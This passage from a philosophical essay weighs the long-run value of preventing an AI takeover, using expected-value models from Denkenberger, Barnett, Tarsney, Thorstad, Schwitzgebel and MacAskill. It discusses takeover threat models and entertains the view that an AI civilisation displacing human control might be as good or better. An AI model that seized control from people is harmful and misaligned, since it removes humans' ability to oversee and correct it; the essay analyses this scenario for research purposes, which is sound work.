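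The post weighs 8 billion present lives against 10²³ future ones, and these figures give a break-even point somewhere between Denkenberger's two:

8 × 10⁹ / 10²³ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁴

If the future holds 10²³ lives and every life counts equally, a difference of 8 parts in 100 trillion between two futures would matter as much as the deaths of everyone alive today. A smaller difference would require the two futures to match more closely than two measurements of the distance from the Earth to the Sun that agree to within about a centimetre. If the future holds 10³⁰ lives, as it might if people settled the supercluster for a billion years, the match would have to be ten million times closer.

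Denkenberger is right that near-perfect equality in value isn't a serious possibility, because nobody has offered a reason to expect it. But the difference needn't be enormous. Grilo objected that whether AI takes over by a given date might slightly affect the value of the future but make a negligible difference in the longer term.

Denkenberger's calculation compares a universe settled entirely by humans with one settled entirely by AI systems, so it assumes that preventing a takeover now secures human control for billions of years. In reply, Barnett considers it more realistic that prevention would only postpone the loss of control. The benefit would then be an extra period of human rule over the Earth, presumably very brief by astronomical standards.

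He doesn't estimate the length of this period. If humans avoid a takeover now but face a constant 1% risk of losing control in each later century, they would keep control for another 100 centuries on average, or 10,000 years. If value accumulates at a steady rate, the benefit of preventing the takeover would then be a hundred-thousandth of what it would be if human control lasted a billion years.

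Even this much smaller benefit could be large compared with the present population. If humans stayed on Earth for those 10,000 years, with about 10¹⁰ people living in each century, 10¹² people would live under human control. If an AI civilisation would have been nine-tenths as valuable, the delay would be worth 10¹¹ lives, or about twelve times the number of people now alive. A delay of only 50 years, which is also brief by astronomical standards, would be worth 500 million lives on the same assumptions.

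Denkenberger replied that he also thinks humans will probably lose control eventually, but that Barnett was treating this as certain. Even if the probability were 99.9999999%, he argued, the stakes would remain astronomical for anyone who thinks the future would be significantly better with humanity in control. Suppose "significantly better" means that an AI future would be worth half as much. A one-in-a-billion chance of lasting control is then worth

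10⁻⁹ × 0.5 × 10²³ = 5 × 10¹³ lives

or about 6,000 times the present population.

If the risk of losing control were a constant 1% per century, the chance of keeping control for a billion years would be 0.99 to the power of ten million, or about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁰⁰. For that chance to be one in a billion, the constant risk would have to be about 0.0002% per century. Denkenberger and Barnett therefore disagree mainly about whether the risk could ever end, or at least become very small.

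### Three ways control could change hands

The three cases below are illustrations with invented rates. Neither Barnett nor Denkenberger proposed them. In each case, if humans avoid the first takeover, they then face a 1% risk per century of a later one. A century of human control is better than a century of AI control by a fixed amount. The difference remaining at any later date is the chance that humans are in control if they avoided the first takeover, minus the chance that they are in control if they didn't.

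Suppose takeover is an absorbing state, meaning AI systems never lose control once they have it, while human control always remains at risk. If h is the risk per century, the fraction of the difference remaining after n centuries is (1 − h)ⁿ, and adding this up over all future centuries gives roughly 1/h. If h is 1%, the total is about 100 centuries. This is Barnett's picture, in which preventing takeover only delays it.

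Now suppose that humans can also make their control permanent, perhaps with the help of AI systems that enforce a constitution, and that they have a chance s of doing so in each century. Sooner or later, one of the two final outcomes occurs. The chance that it is secure human control is

s / (s + h)

If s is 0.1% and h is 1%, the permanent share of the difference is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, even though humans are ten times as likely to lose control in any century as to secure it.

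Even a much smaller s would matter. If s were one in ten million per century, the permanent share would be about 10⁻⁵. Over a billion years, a share of that size would be worth another 10,000 years of human control, which is as long as the whole delay in Barnett's picture. Denkenberger's one-in-a-billion chance corresponds to an s of one in 100 billion per century.

It is also possible that nobody's control is ever permanent. Suppose humans lose control with probability h in each century and, once they have lost it, regain it with probability g. If x is the chance that humans are in control in one century, their chance in the next is

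x(1 − h) + (1 − x)g = g + (1 − h − g)x

The same rule applies whether or not humans avoided the first takeover. Subtracting the chance that humans are in control in one future from the chance in the other cancels the constant term g, so the difference shrinks by a fraction h + g each century. If humans have a 1% chance per century of losing control (h) and a 0.1% chance of regaining it (g), the difference halves about every 6,300 years. The chance that humans are in control eventually approaches about 9% in both futures, whether or not the first takeover happened. A chance of recovery makes takeover less bad, but it also means the benefit of preventing one doesn't last as long.

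| Difference remaining | Only takeover is absorbing | Takeover and secure human control are absorbing | Neither is absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 years | 37% | 39% | 33% |
| After 100,000 years | 0.004% | 9% | 0.002% |
| After a billion years | Effectively 0 | 9% | Effectively 0 |
| Extra human control over a billion years | 10,000 years | 91 million years | 9,100 years |

The cases look much the same for the first 10,000 years, so even a civilisation with several thousand years of records would struggle to tell which one it was in. Over a billion years, the case where human control can be made secure is worth about 9,000 times as much as the others. Someone who gives that case a 1% chance, and is 99% sure that control can never be made secure, should expect preventing takeover to gain about 920,000 years of human control, almost all of it from the 1% case.

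The difference in value could disappear even if human control were permanent. People might use their control badly, or an AI civilisation might improve until it was just as good. The models assume a fixed gap per century, so any tendency for the gap to close would have to be added to the rates above.

### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney develops a more detailed model of how our influence on the future fades. He considers attempts to put the world into a lasting better state. Such an attempt makes a lasting difference only if the better state persists and the world would otherwise have stayed in the worse state. Tarsney calls the second condition complement persistence, and it fails if humans can regain control after a takeover.

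Tarsney's main example is a gift of $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction. The gift aims to make it more likely that the part of the universe we can reach contains an intelligent civilisation. Its benefit lasts until the first "exogenous nullifying event", after which it no longer matters which state the world started in. These events can be negative, such as a war or an engineered disease that destroys civilisation, or positive, such as another species evolving intelligence or aliens arriving where no civilisation existed.

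The expected value of the gift is

EV = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ · n(u(t − tₗ))] e^(−rt) dt

where time t runs from a thousand years from now until the last stars burn out, about 10¹⁴ years later. The other symbols are:

- p, the increase in the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years
- vₑ, the value a civilisation produces on Earth each year
- vₛ, the value it produces each year around each star it has settled
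- n, the number of stars within a given distance of Earth
- u, the speed of settlement, and tₗ, the time at which it begins
- r, the expected number of nullifying events per year.

The bracketed part is what civilisation is worth at time t, and e^(−rt) is the chance that no nullifying event has yet occurred.

Tarsney chooses most of the numbers to be unfavourable to prioritising the far future. He supposes that if everyone worked only on humanity's survival for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people. He compares this use of the million dollars with spending it on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would save about 333 lives.

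| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average wait for one | Value of the gift with space settlement | Value if humans stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The last two columns are multiples of the value of the public health spending. With space settlement, the gift does more good if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years. If humans stay on Earth, r must be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one event every 83 million years.

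Settlement makes such a difference because the number of reachable stars grows with the cube of time, and the integral of t³e^(−rt), where r is the annual rate of nullifying events, is proportional to 1/r⁴. Over much of the range, making these events ten times rarer makes the gift ten thousand times as valuable. If r is 10⁻⁵, 99% of that value arrives within about a million years, rather than billions.

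These results don't apply directly to takeover. An AI civilisation that displaced humanity would still be an intelligent civilisation, so Tarsney's universe would stay in the better state after a takeover. To apply the model to takeover, the better state has to be human control, and vₑ and vₛ have to stand for the difference between human and AI control. The rate r at which the difference fades then combines the chances of losing and regaining control, as in the case where neither state was absorbing.

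A risk of 1% per century is about 10⁻⁴ per year, only just inside Tarsney's limit for a settled future. If the AI civilisation were nine-tenths as good as the human one, the values in the table would be a tenth as large, and a gift that did as much to prevent takeover would be worth about 0.33 instead of 3.3. The break-even value of r would fall only from 0.000135 to about 0.000076, because value depends steeply on r. In this part of the model, a tenfold error about how much better human control would be matters less than a twofold error about how long it would last.

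Tarsney is reasonably confident that r is below 10⁻² per year in his extinction example, but he can't rule out a value as low as 10⁻²⁰. The rate of positive events depends partly on how often alien civilisations arise, and estimates of that span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

To deal with this uncertainty, we should average the chances of survival under each possible rate, rather than the rates themselves. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, gives an example. The economist Nicholas Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought at least ten times too high. Suppose we find 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible. Humanity has almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years if the risk is 0.1%, but about a 37% chance if it is 0.01%. The overall chance is therefore about 18%, whereas the average of the two rates would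 imply 0.4%. Over longer periods, the overall chance depends increasingly on the lower rate, because the longer a civilisation lasts, the more likely it is that the risk was low all along.

Tarsney finds that even a small probability that r is low is enough to favour the gift. He assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to space settlement and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is 10⁻⁶ or lower. The gift is then worth at least 47 times as much as the public health spending. If he adds a one-in-a-million chance that civilisations surround their stars with computers running happy minds, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that settlement proceeds at 80% of the speed of light, the gift is worth about 160 billion times as much.

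### What happens if later risk stays high

People who worry about takeover often think the danger is great and will remain so for a long time. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that such a danger can make prevention less valuable.

He starts with a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century of human existence has value v, the risk of extinction is r in every century (r is now a rate per century), and nothing of value follows extinction. The value of the future is

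v(1 − r) / r

which is 4v if r is 20% and 999v if r is 0.1%. Now suppose people can reduce the risk by a fraction f in their own century only. This turns out to be worth fv, whatever r is. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth removes two percentage points, but a civilisation that survives this century can expect only five centuries in total, counting this one. Two per cent of five centuries is a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, the same effort removes only a fifth of a percentage point, but there are fifty centuries to save, and the answer is again a tenth of a century.

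If people can instead remove a fixed number of percentage points of risk, their work is worth less when the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in an economic model of concern for future generations, where a greater danger of extinction makes long-term investments less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction.

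The same algebra applies to takeover if v is how much more valuable a century of human control is than a century of AI control, and takeover is irreversible. Denkenberger's pessimism about eventual disempowerment then counts against his conclusion, unless it allows for a period of very low risk.

If the future grows more valuable over time, survival is worth much more, but a civilisation at high risk is unlikely to last long enough to see much of that growth. If the value of a century increases with the cube of time, as it might during space settlement, and the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 times the value of the present century. If the risk is 0.2% per century, the same proportional cut is worth about 75 million times the value of the present century.

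Thorstad also considers actions that reduce the risk in every century at once. With a constant value per century, these are worth

[f / (1 − f)] × (v / r)

If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century. If the risk is 1%, the same cut is worth 11 centuries, while a cut that lasts only one century is worth a tenth of a century. The difference between lasting and temporary cuts matters for the disagreement about delay. Shutting down one dangerous AI system might postpone a takeover, but learning how to build trustworthy systems could also make later takeovers less likely.

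Thorstad thinks pessimists' best hope is the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which today's great danger is temporary and later centuries will be much safer. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period and 0.1% after it. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.4 if it lasts twenty. If the later risk is 0.01%, the figure for two dangerous centuries rises to 160. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will be over by Monday, she should do all she can to survive the weekend, but if it will last a year, she might as well enjoy the time she has.

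A lower risk of takeover per century gives humans much more time to become safe. If the risk is 1% per century, they have a 37% chance of keeping control for 10,000 years, but at 20% the chance is about one in five billion. So there can still be a long-run case for preventing takeover even if the danger lasts a long time, provided the risk in each century is modest.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safe. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but he finds it hard to imagine a few Martian colonists holding out against a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth. He also doubts that richer societies will spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero, because, he argues, new technology causes most of the risk and societies may not spend their money so sensibly. He leaves aside the idea that AI might end the danger, for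 example by putting civilisation under a single authority. This omission matters a lot for takeover, because AI could be both the main threat to human control and the main means of securing it.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to call human survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. If he is right, the paper argues, the case for reducing extinction risk needn't rely on tiny probabilities. But humanity can survive without keeping control, as in Bales's example of a flourishing Earth in a galaxy run by AI systems.

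### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Someone with an ordinary attitude to risk can take a 9%, or even a 1%, probability of lasting human control seriously. Denkenberger's one in a billion is harder to accept. By his arithmetic, an agent trying to maximize the expected number of lives saved should let everyone now alive die to create that chance, even though the sacrifice would almost certainly achieve nothing.

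Philosophers call this sort of reasoning fanatical. To measure roughly how far a choice depends on it, Tarsney suggests ignoring the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and finding how large that probability must be before a different option looks best. On his cautious assumptions, the case for the $1 million gift could depend on outcomes with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On more favourable assumptions about the future and what the gift can do, one might have to ignore a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more to reject it. He makes no firm recommendation, because philosophers don't agree on how to modify expected value to avoid fanaticism.

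A tiny chance of making a difference is less troubling when many people's small chances add up to a much larger one. A seat belt is very unlikely to save its wearer's life on any one trip, but across millions of trips, seat belts will almost certainly save somebody. Likewise, a single donor has very little chance of preventing a takeover, but if a million people's efforts together reduced the risk by five percentage points, it would be odd to call each of them a fanatic. The chance that human control can ever be made permanent doesn't add up across people in this way, because everyone who works to prevent takeover is relying on the same fact. If permanent control is impossible, all their efforts together can only delay a takeover.

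Always rejecting small chances of helping the far future also creates problems. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) considers the view that a certain benefit to everyone alive today is always better than a chance of at most one in a thousand of benefiting future people, however many there are. He argues that anyone who holds this view must accept at least one very unattractive claim about which outcomes are better. For example, its supporters usually also want to deny that a great future is better than a great present, even with no risk involved. They must then sometimes prefer an outcome with lower total well-being, lower average well-being and more inequality. Wilkinson concludes that critics of prioritizing the far future would do better to dispute the facts about what we can influence.

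His argument gives Denkenberger only limited support. Someone could act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping enough future people but not on a one-in-a-billion chance. For anyone who does accept arbitrarily small chances, the size of the future matters more than Bostrom thought. If an AI future is worth half as much as a human one and there are 10²³ lives at stake, a chance of lasting control outweighs the present population only if it is greater than about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. With 10⁴⁵ lives, the threshold falls to 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance that small from zero.

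### Knowing the sign first

All these calculations assume that human control is better. If it is worse, it does more harm the longer it lasts, and a small chance of making it permanent is a small chance of a vast loss. Tarsney has to make a similar assumption when he includes stars surrounded by happy computers, namely that the value of settling a star, averaged over every less favourable scenario, isn't negative.

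In his first comment, Denkenberger infers that takeover would have enormous long-term implications because the two futures are very unlikely to be equal. That may be true, but it gives no reason to choose one future over the other. In his second, he applies his argument only to people who already think that humanity would do significantly better.

Suppose one future is worth twice as much as the other, but we aren't sure which. With a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting control, the expected gain from preventing takeover is 5 × 10¹³ lives multiplied by the difference between the chance that the human future is better and the chance that it is worse. At even odds, the gain is zero. It outweighs 8 billion lives if we are more than 50.008% confident that the human future is better.

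This calculation is hard to use, even though the threshold looks easy to meet, because a small change in confidence can reverse the sign of the result. Someone whose confidence fell from 51% to 49% would go from expecting a gain of 10¹² lives, more than a hundred times the present population, to expecting a loss of the same size. Few people could explain why they should be 51% confident and not 49%. Better estimates of how long human control might last wouldn't help them, because persistence multiplies the expected difference without changing its sign. They would need evidence about what humans and AI systems would do with the future, and a reason to think that evidence will still apply after both have changed a great deal.

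## Arguments that effects on the far future cannot be predicted

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we can't justifiably expect anything we do today to improve the world a billion years from now by more than a negligible amount. He concludes that such distant effects shouldn't influence our decisions at all. He gives three separate arguments. If any of them works, the billion-year future gives us no reason to prevent an AI takeover, even if that future might in fact be much better under human control.

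### Infinitely many effects

The first argument starts from physics. Schwitzgebel thinks the most straightforward reading of current theory is that time continues forever after the last stars burn out, and that chance fluctuations will eventually produce new galaxies. If you raise your hand now, you move particles that move other particles, which will one day affect whether an astronomer in one of those galaxies wins a prize or a diplomat gets cancer. Almost everything we do therefore has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

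Suppose someone can give a million dollars to an effective charity, with benefit m, or spend it on burning down the house of a neighbour whose dog annoys them, with benefit n. Once the infinite effects are included, the two actions are worth m + ∞ − ∞ and n + ∞ − ∞. Neither sum is defined, so we can't say that giving to the charity is better. Doubting the physics behind the infinite effects doesn't help much, because even a 0.1% chance of an undefined value makes the expected value undefined.

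One reply is to compare the two actions at each location before summing. If we have no idea whether charity or arson would be better for a particular astronomer in the remote future, the expected difference at her location is zero. The same is true at every other remote location, so only m − n remains. Tarsney and Wilkinson have proposed roughly this principle. Schwitzgebel doubts that it covers every case, because the value at some locations might be infinite or undefined.

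The argument would also undermine not only concern for the distant future but also judgments most people are sure of, such as that charity is better than arson. Schwitzgebel avoids this by ignoring very remote effects. He accepts that someone who cares about the long term could do this too, by ignoring everything after the stars burn out, but he thinks this is a significant concession. If we may ignore effects after that date because they are unpredictable, we may have to ignore much earlier ones too. That depends on how unpredictable the earlier effects are, which is the subject of his second argument.

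### Dolphins and nuclear war

Schwitzgebel claims that we can't tell which present actions would make things better over a billion years. To support this, he constructs arguments that appeal to long-run effects and reach conclusions almost nobody accepts.

In the first scenario, humanity is nearly certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years. A planet with humans and other thriving species, such as dolphins, produces X units of value a year. A planet with only the other species produces X/100, and one damaged by our self-destruction produces X/200. The next billion years are worth 10⁷X if humans die out peacefully now, but only about 5 × 10⁶X if we survive for a while and then destroy ourselves. On these assumptions, it would be better for humans to die out now, for the sake of the other species.

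On these numbers, the conclusion reverses if humans have more than about a 0.5% chance of lasting the full billion years. Schwitzgebel anticipates this objection and answers that if humans were gone, the descendants of dolphins or bonobos might become intelligent, care more about play and love than about technology, and have a better chance than humans of lasting that long.

In his second example, starting a nuclear war raises the chance that humanity survives the next 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%. The war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise it frightens the survivors into being more careful, which cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century.

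In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, Richard Chappell finds it far-fetched that a rebuilt civilisation would learn much from a disaster in its distant past. He points out that people were failing to invest seriously in preventing pandemics even after two years of living through one. Schwitzgebel's figures support Chappell's doubt, since they imply that the survivors would have to remain more careful for about 5,000 years just to make up for the initial 5% risk.

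Schwitzgebel argues that such stories are easy to invent and that we have no good way of testing them, so we tend to believe the ones we like. He isn't recommending extinction or nuclear war. He thinks we should treat the odds of good and bad outcomes as exactly even, or else accept that calculations of this sort are more likely to mislead us than to help. The odds have to be exactly even because the stakes are so vast that even a split of 50.1% to 49.9% would favour one side.

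Chappell replies that being able to imagine a story on each side doesn't make the two stories equally likely. A child you save from drowning might grow up to be the next Hitler, but that is no reason to let the child drown. He thinks we should presume that greater wealth, knowledge and ability to solve problems are good for humanity in the long run, just as education is usually good for a person, unless someone gives a specific reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel answers that there is such a reason, because humanity's greater abilities make it more likely to destroy itself in the 21st century than it was in the 17th. Chappell grants that particular technologies can be dangerous but keeps the general presumption.

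Chappell makes the stronger case in the exchange about nuclear war, but his presumption is little help in judging AI takeover, because an AI civilisation would probably have more wealth, knowledge and problem-solving ability than a human one. To prefer human control, we need some reason to expect that humans would make better use of them.

### Random effects and conflicting evidence

The philosopher James Lenman raised a similar worry in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the consequences of our actions determine what we ought to do. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he argues that actions that affect which people come into existence have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important actions clearly have this effect, and a great many trivial ones help to cause actions that do. The consequences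 we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman concludes that if consequentialism is true, we have no idea what we ought to do.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her delays both of you, and then other people, by at least a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who does different things and has different descendants.

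Greaves thinks the number of people affected grows with each generation, so such effects don't die away. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out almost exactly. Suppose each effect makes the world better or worse by one unit, at random. The total will typically be about 80 units from zero after 10,000 effects, and about 800 units after a million. The good and bad effects largely offset each other, but the remainder grows with the square root of the number of effects, and could easily be much larger than the benefit to the old lady.

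But Greaves doesn't think this should stop you from helping her. You have no more reason to expect that helping will lead to the birth of a tyrant than that walking past will. If you give both possibilities the same probability, they cancel out, and helping has the higher expected value because of its foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

Greaves's solution relies on a principle of indifference, which says that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman rejects this principle, which can produce contradictions. If you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, you might think it equally likely to be red or not red, so the chance of red is one half. But you might also think each of ten colours is equally likely, so the chance of red is one tenth. Greaves argues that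 the principle is far less problematic in cases like the old lady's than Lenman supposes. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* replies that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to expect both good and bad systematic long-run effects and don't know how to weigh them. Bed nets, for instance, prevent deaths from malaria, but distributing them may also change population size, economic growth and what governments provide. We have some evidence about each of these effects, so we can't assume they are as likely to help as to harm.

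AI takeover involves both kinds of cluelessness. It would change who is born and where later storms form, and these effects give us no reason to prefer either future. But whether humans or AI systems would govern better is a complex question, because there are reasons on each side and none is cancelled by an equal and opposite consideration. People know from experience that suffering matters, and if they stay in control they can still hand control to AI later, but they also farm animals on a vast scale and sometimes submit to dictators. Developers train AI systems to be kind, but the systems may have no feelings and might pursue goals of no value.

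Someone could respond by choosing a single probability anyway. Suppose the human future is worth 100 and the AI future is worth either 50 or 150. Someone who is 60% confident that the human future is better should expect human control to be worth 10 more. But if the evidence supports any confidence from 40% to 70%, the expected advantage of human control ranges from −10 to +20.

This is worse than having exactly even odds, where any small near-term benefit would settle the choice. If the range runs from −10 to +20, adding a near-term benefit of 1 changes it to −9 to +21, which still includes both negative and positive values, so the choice remains unsettled. To decide on near-term grounds, we would need a further rule that lets us set aside the unresolved long-run effects.

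*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an EA Forum post that shares its title with Lenman's paper, argues that large effects we can't foresee don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. This is a good reply when the unforeseen effects are like those of helping the old lady. It is less convincing for AI takeover, where we can identify some of the considerations but can't agree on how much weight to give them.

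### Small chances that compound

Schwitzgebel's third argument is that even if we can tell which actions would improve the far future, the improvement is too unlikely to matter. For a donation today to produce a trillion extra happy lives after a billion years, it must start an unbroken chain of events, each of which happens because of the donation and is necessary for the final outcome. The chain breaks if a later disaster undoes the donation's effect, or if the good outcome would have happened anyway.

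If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Schwitzgebel notes that one vote has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding an election with ten million voters. He thinks the chance of producing a trillion lives a billion years from now must be many orders of magnitude smaller, because many billions of people with other plans will live closer to that date and be better placed to affect it.

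Chappell's objection is that the risk need not continue at the same rate. Humanity might spread across so many star systems that no single disaster could reach them all, or a friendly AI with almost godlike powers might protect us from ourselves. Even a modest chance of either would leave the expected stakes enormous. Schwitzgebel at first conceded that a credence of about 1% in long-term survival might be reasonable, which would only divide the stakes by 100, though he later said he was unsure about this. (Chappell's second route has an obvious drawback here, since an AI with those powers would also be well placed to take control.)

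In the full version of his argument, Schwitzgebel allows a 1% chance that humanity nearly eliminates extinction risk and secures good values within 10,000 years. He then assumes a 1% chance per million years that something ends this state. The chance that it both begins and lasts a billion years is

0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in 2.3 million. That isn't small enough to make his case. Suppose people's combined efforts reduced the risk of takeover by one percentage point, AI control would otherwise have lasted, and an AI civilisation would be nine-tenths as good as a human one. With Bostrom's 10²³ people alive at a time, the expected benefit in the first century after the billion-year mark would still be worth about 4 × 10¹³ lives.

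The benefit becomes negligible only if many more things have to go right. Schwitzgebel suggests one lucky event, with a one-in-ten chance, every million years, which reduces the odds to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This assumes that civilisation never becomes stable enough to stop depending on luck. He finds it hard to believe that we could bind creative and intelligent descendants to our values for ever, and he may be right. But his argument requires near certainty that lasting stability won't happen, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of it is far greater than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

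Schwitzgebel's conclusion also applies only to the distant future. He thinks unpredictable effects will overwhelm our influence at some point between a thousand and a billion years from now, but he doesn't specify when within that range. He supports work on AI risk for the sake of our grandchildren and, much more tentatively, people living 600 years from now.

### How quickly large effects become unlikely

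David Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that the long-term effects of a choice should sometimes matter more than its short-term effects, but much less often than many people suppose. His first reason is rapid diminution, which occurs when the probability of an effect falls faster than its size grows.

Two examples from Schwitzgebel show how much this matters. Suppose a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a trillion happy lives, and each tenfold larger outcome is one-tenth as likely. Each outcome then adds one expected life, so the total is 39 if the largest possible outcome is 10⁵⁰ lives. Now suppose the chance of producing a trillion lives is 1 in 10¹⁶, and each tenfold larger outcome is one-twentieth as likely. The outcomes then add 1/10,000 of an expected life, 1/20,000, 1/40,000 and so on, and the total never exceeds 1/5,000, even if there is no limit on the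 size of the future.

Thorstad expects most choices to resemble the second example, because large changes rarely seem to last. For instance, several decades after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas.

His second reason concerns effects that might last but could be good or bad. The Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western history, yet even now it is hard to say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad thinks we should start with no expectation in either direction, and revise this only slightly when a forecast is unreliable. In a model he borrows from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, we should multiply a forecast by

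D = 1 / (1 + σε² / σU²)

where σU measures how widely the true values might vary and σε measures the error in the forecast. If the typical error is ten times as large as the typical true value, D is about 1%. A forecast that takeover would cost 50 units should then lead us to expect a loss of only about 0.5.

This correction shrinks the expected difference but never changes its sign. If the stakes are astronomical, 1% of them is still astronomical. The argument is therefore much stronger when combined with rapid diminution, which assigns vast effects a very low prior probability, or when the forecast contains no information about direction.

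Thorstad's third reason is that people don't know about many of their options. For example, treating a certain group of seventeen children for blindness, on exactly the right days, might greatly improve the long-term future. But no donor could identify those children and days, so this possibility doesn't help someone choose between blindness charities.

The main exception he allows is the Space Guard Survey, an American programme that found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. Preventing extinction could have a lasting effect, astronomers can predict asteroid orbits well, and Congress knew the option existed. We can also judge whether preventing extinction is good by answering only one question about value, which is whether humanity's continued existence is good.

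Thorstad puts the survey's cost at about $7 per expected future life saved, but this appears to be a mistake. He assumes that such an impact happens once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that 10¹³ future lives are at stake. If early warning always prevented extinction, a century of protection would save about 1,700 expected lives, at roughly $42,000 each. The best global health charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. If the future contains 10¹⁵ lives, the survey's cost falls to about $420 per life. His exception can therefore still hold, but it depends on a larger future than he suggests.

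He is more doubtful about efforts to prevent AI catastrophes. There is much less evidence about rogue AI than about asteroids, and even rich donors may struggle to change such a large industry. For example, people in the effective altruism movement invested at least $30 million in OpenAI, hoping to make AI development safer, and many later felt that OpenAI had not been a strong advocate for safety. Such efforts could even increase the risk by funding a company that goes on to build dangerous systems.

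These doubts are about whether we can prevent takeover, and they don't imply that its effects would be small. A villager who can't stop a dam from bursting may still know that the flood will destroy the village. But the value of preventing takeover is harder to judge than the value of asteroid detection, because we have to compare humanity's future with the one AI systems would create, rather than just know that humanity's future is good.

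### MacAskill's parity argument

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill challenges people who think we can predict the long-run effects of extinction but not much else. He argues that if they know only that some civilisation is better than none, they have a long-run reason to prevent extinction but not AI takeover. If they also think human civilisations are better than AI ones, they must explain why they can't say whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

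| What we can judge in advance | Long-run reason to prevent extinction | Long-run reason to prevent takeover | Long-run reason to prefer American or Chinese dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the far future | No | No | No |
| Only that some civilisation is better than none | Yes | No | No |
| Also that human civilisations are better than AI ones | Yes | Yes | No, but this needs a justification |
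| Also which human civilisations are better | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone in the third row might say that AI and human civilisations would differ far more than American-led and Chinese-led ones. Thorstad's formula helps show when this answer is good. Suppose our forecasts have a typical error of 10 in both cases, American-led and Chinese-led futures typically differ by 5, and human and AI futures typically differ by 20. We should then expect only 20% of the difference we forecast between the American-led and Chinese-led futures, but 80% of the difference we forecast between the human and AI futures. So it could be reasonable to rank the human and AI futures but not the American-led and Chinese-led ones.

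But we probably know less about future AI systems than about two countries with long histories. If the typical error in forecasts about AI is 40 instead of 10, we should believe only 20% of those forecasts too, and the justification no longer holds. Someone can therefore defend the third row only if their evidence about AI values is good enough relative to the size of the difference. Evidence that AI systems would be very different from us isn't enough, because they could be different and better.

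MacAskill still thinks we can have lasting and predictable effects on the quality of civilisation as well as on its survival. He counts an event as having such an effect if it could easily have gone the other way, its effects would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it should change how valuable we expect the future to be. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than extinction or takeover. On this view, someone who opposes takeover for long-run reasons should probably also care a great deal about which humans end up in charge.

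### The size of an unpredictable difference

Even if nobody can tell whether humans or AI systems would build the better civilisation, the difference between the two futures could be enormous. If a coin toss each century made the human future one unit better or worse than the AI future, the total gap after a billion years would typically be about 2,500 units. If a single toss at the time of takeover decided which future was better by one unit in every century, the gap would be ten million units. In both cases, the two futures have equal expected value before any coin is tossed.

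These arguments would show only that nobody has a long-run reason to prefer an AI civilisation or a human one, so Barnett can't use them to show that the two would be about equally good. Supporters of AI succession would lose their long-run case, since they too claim to know which future would be better. We would then have to judge a takeover by the effects we can foresee, and if it killed everyone now alive, those would count heavily against it.

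## Whether influence fades with time or with change

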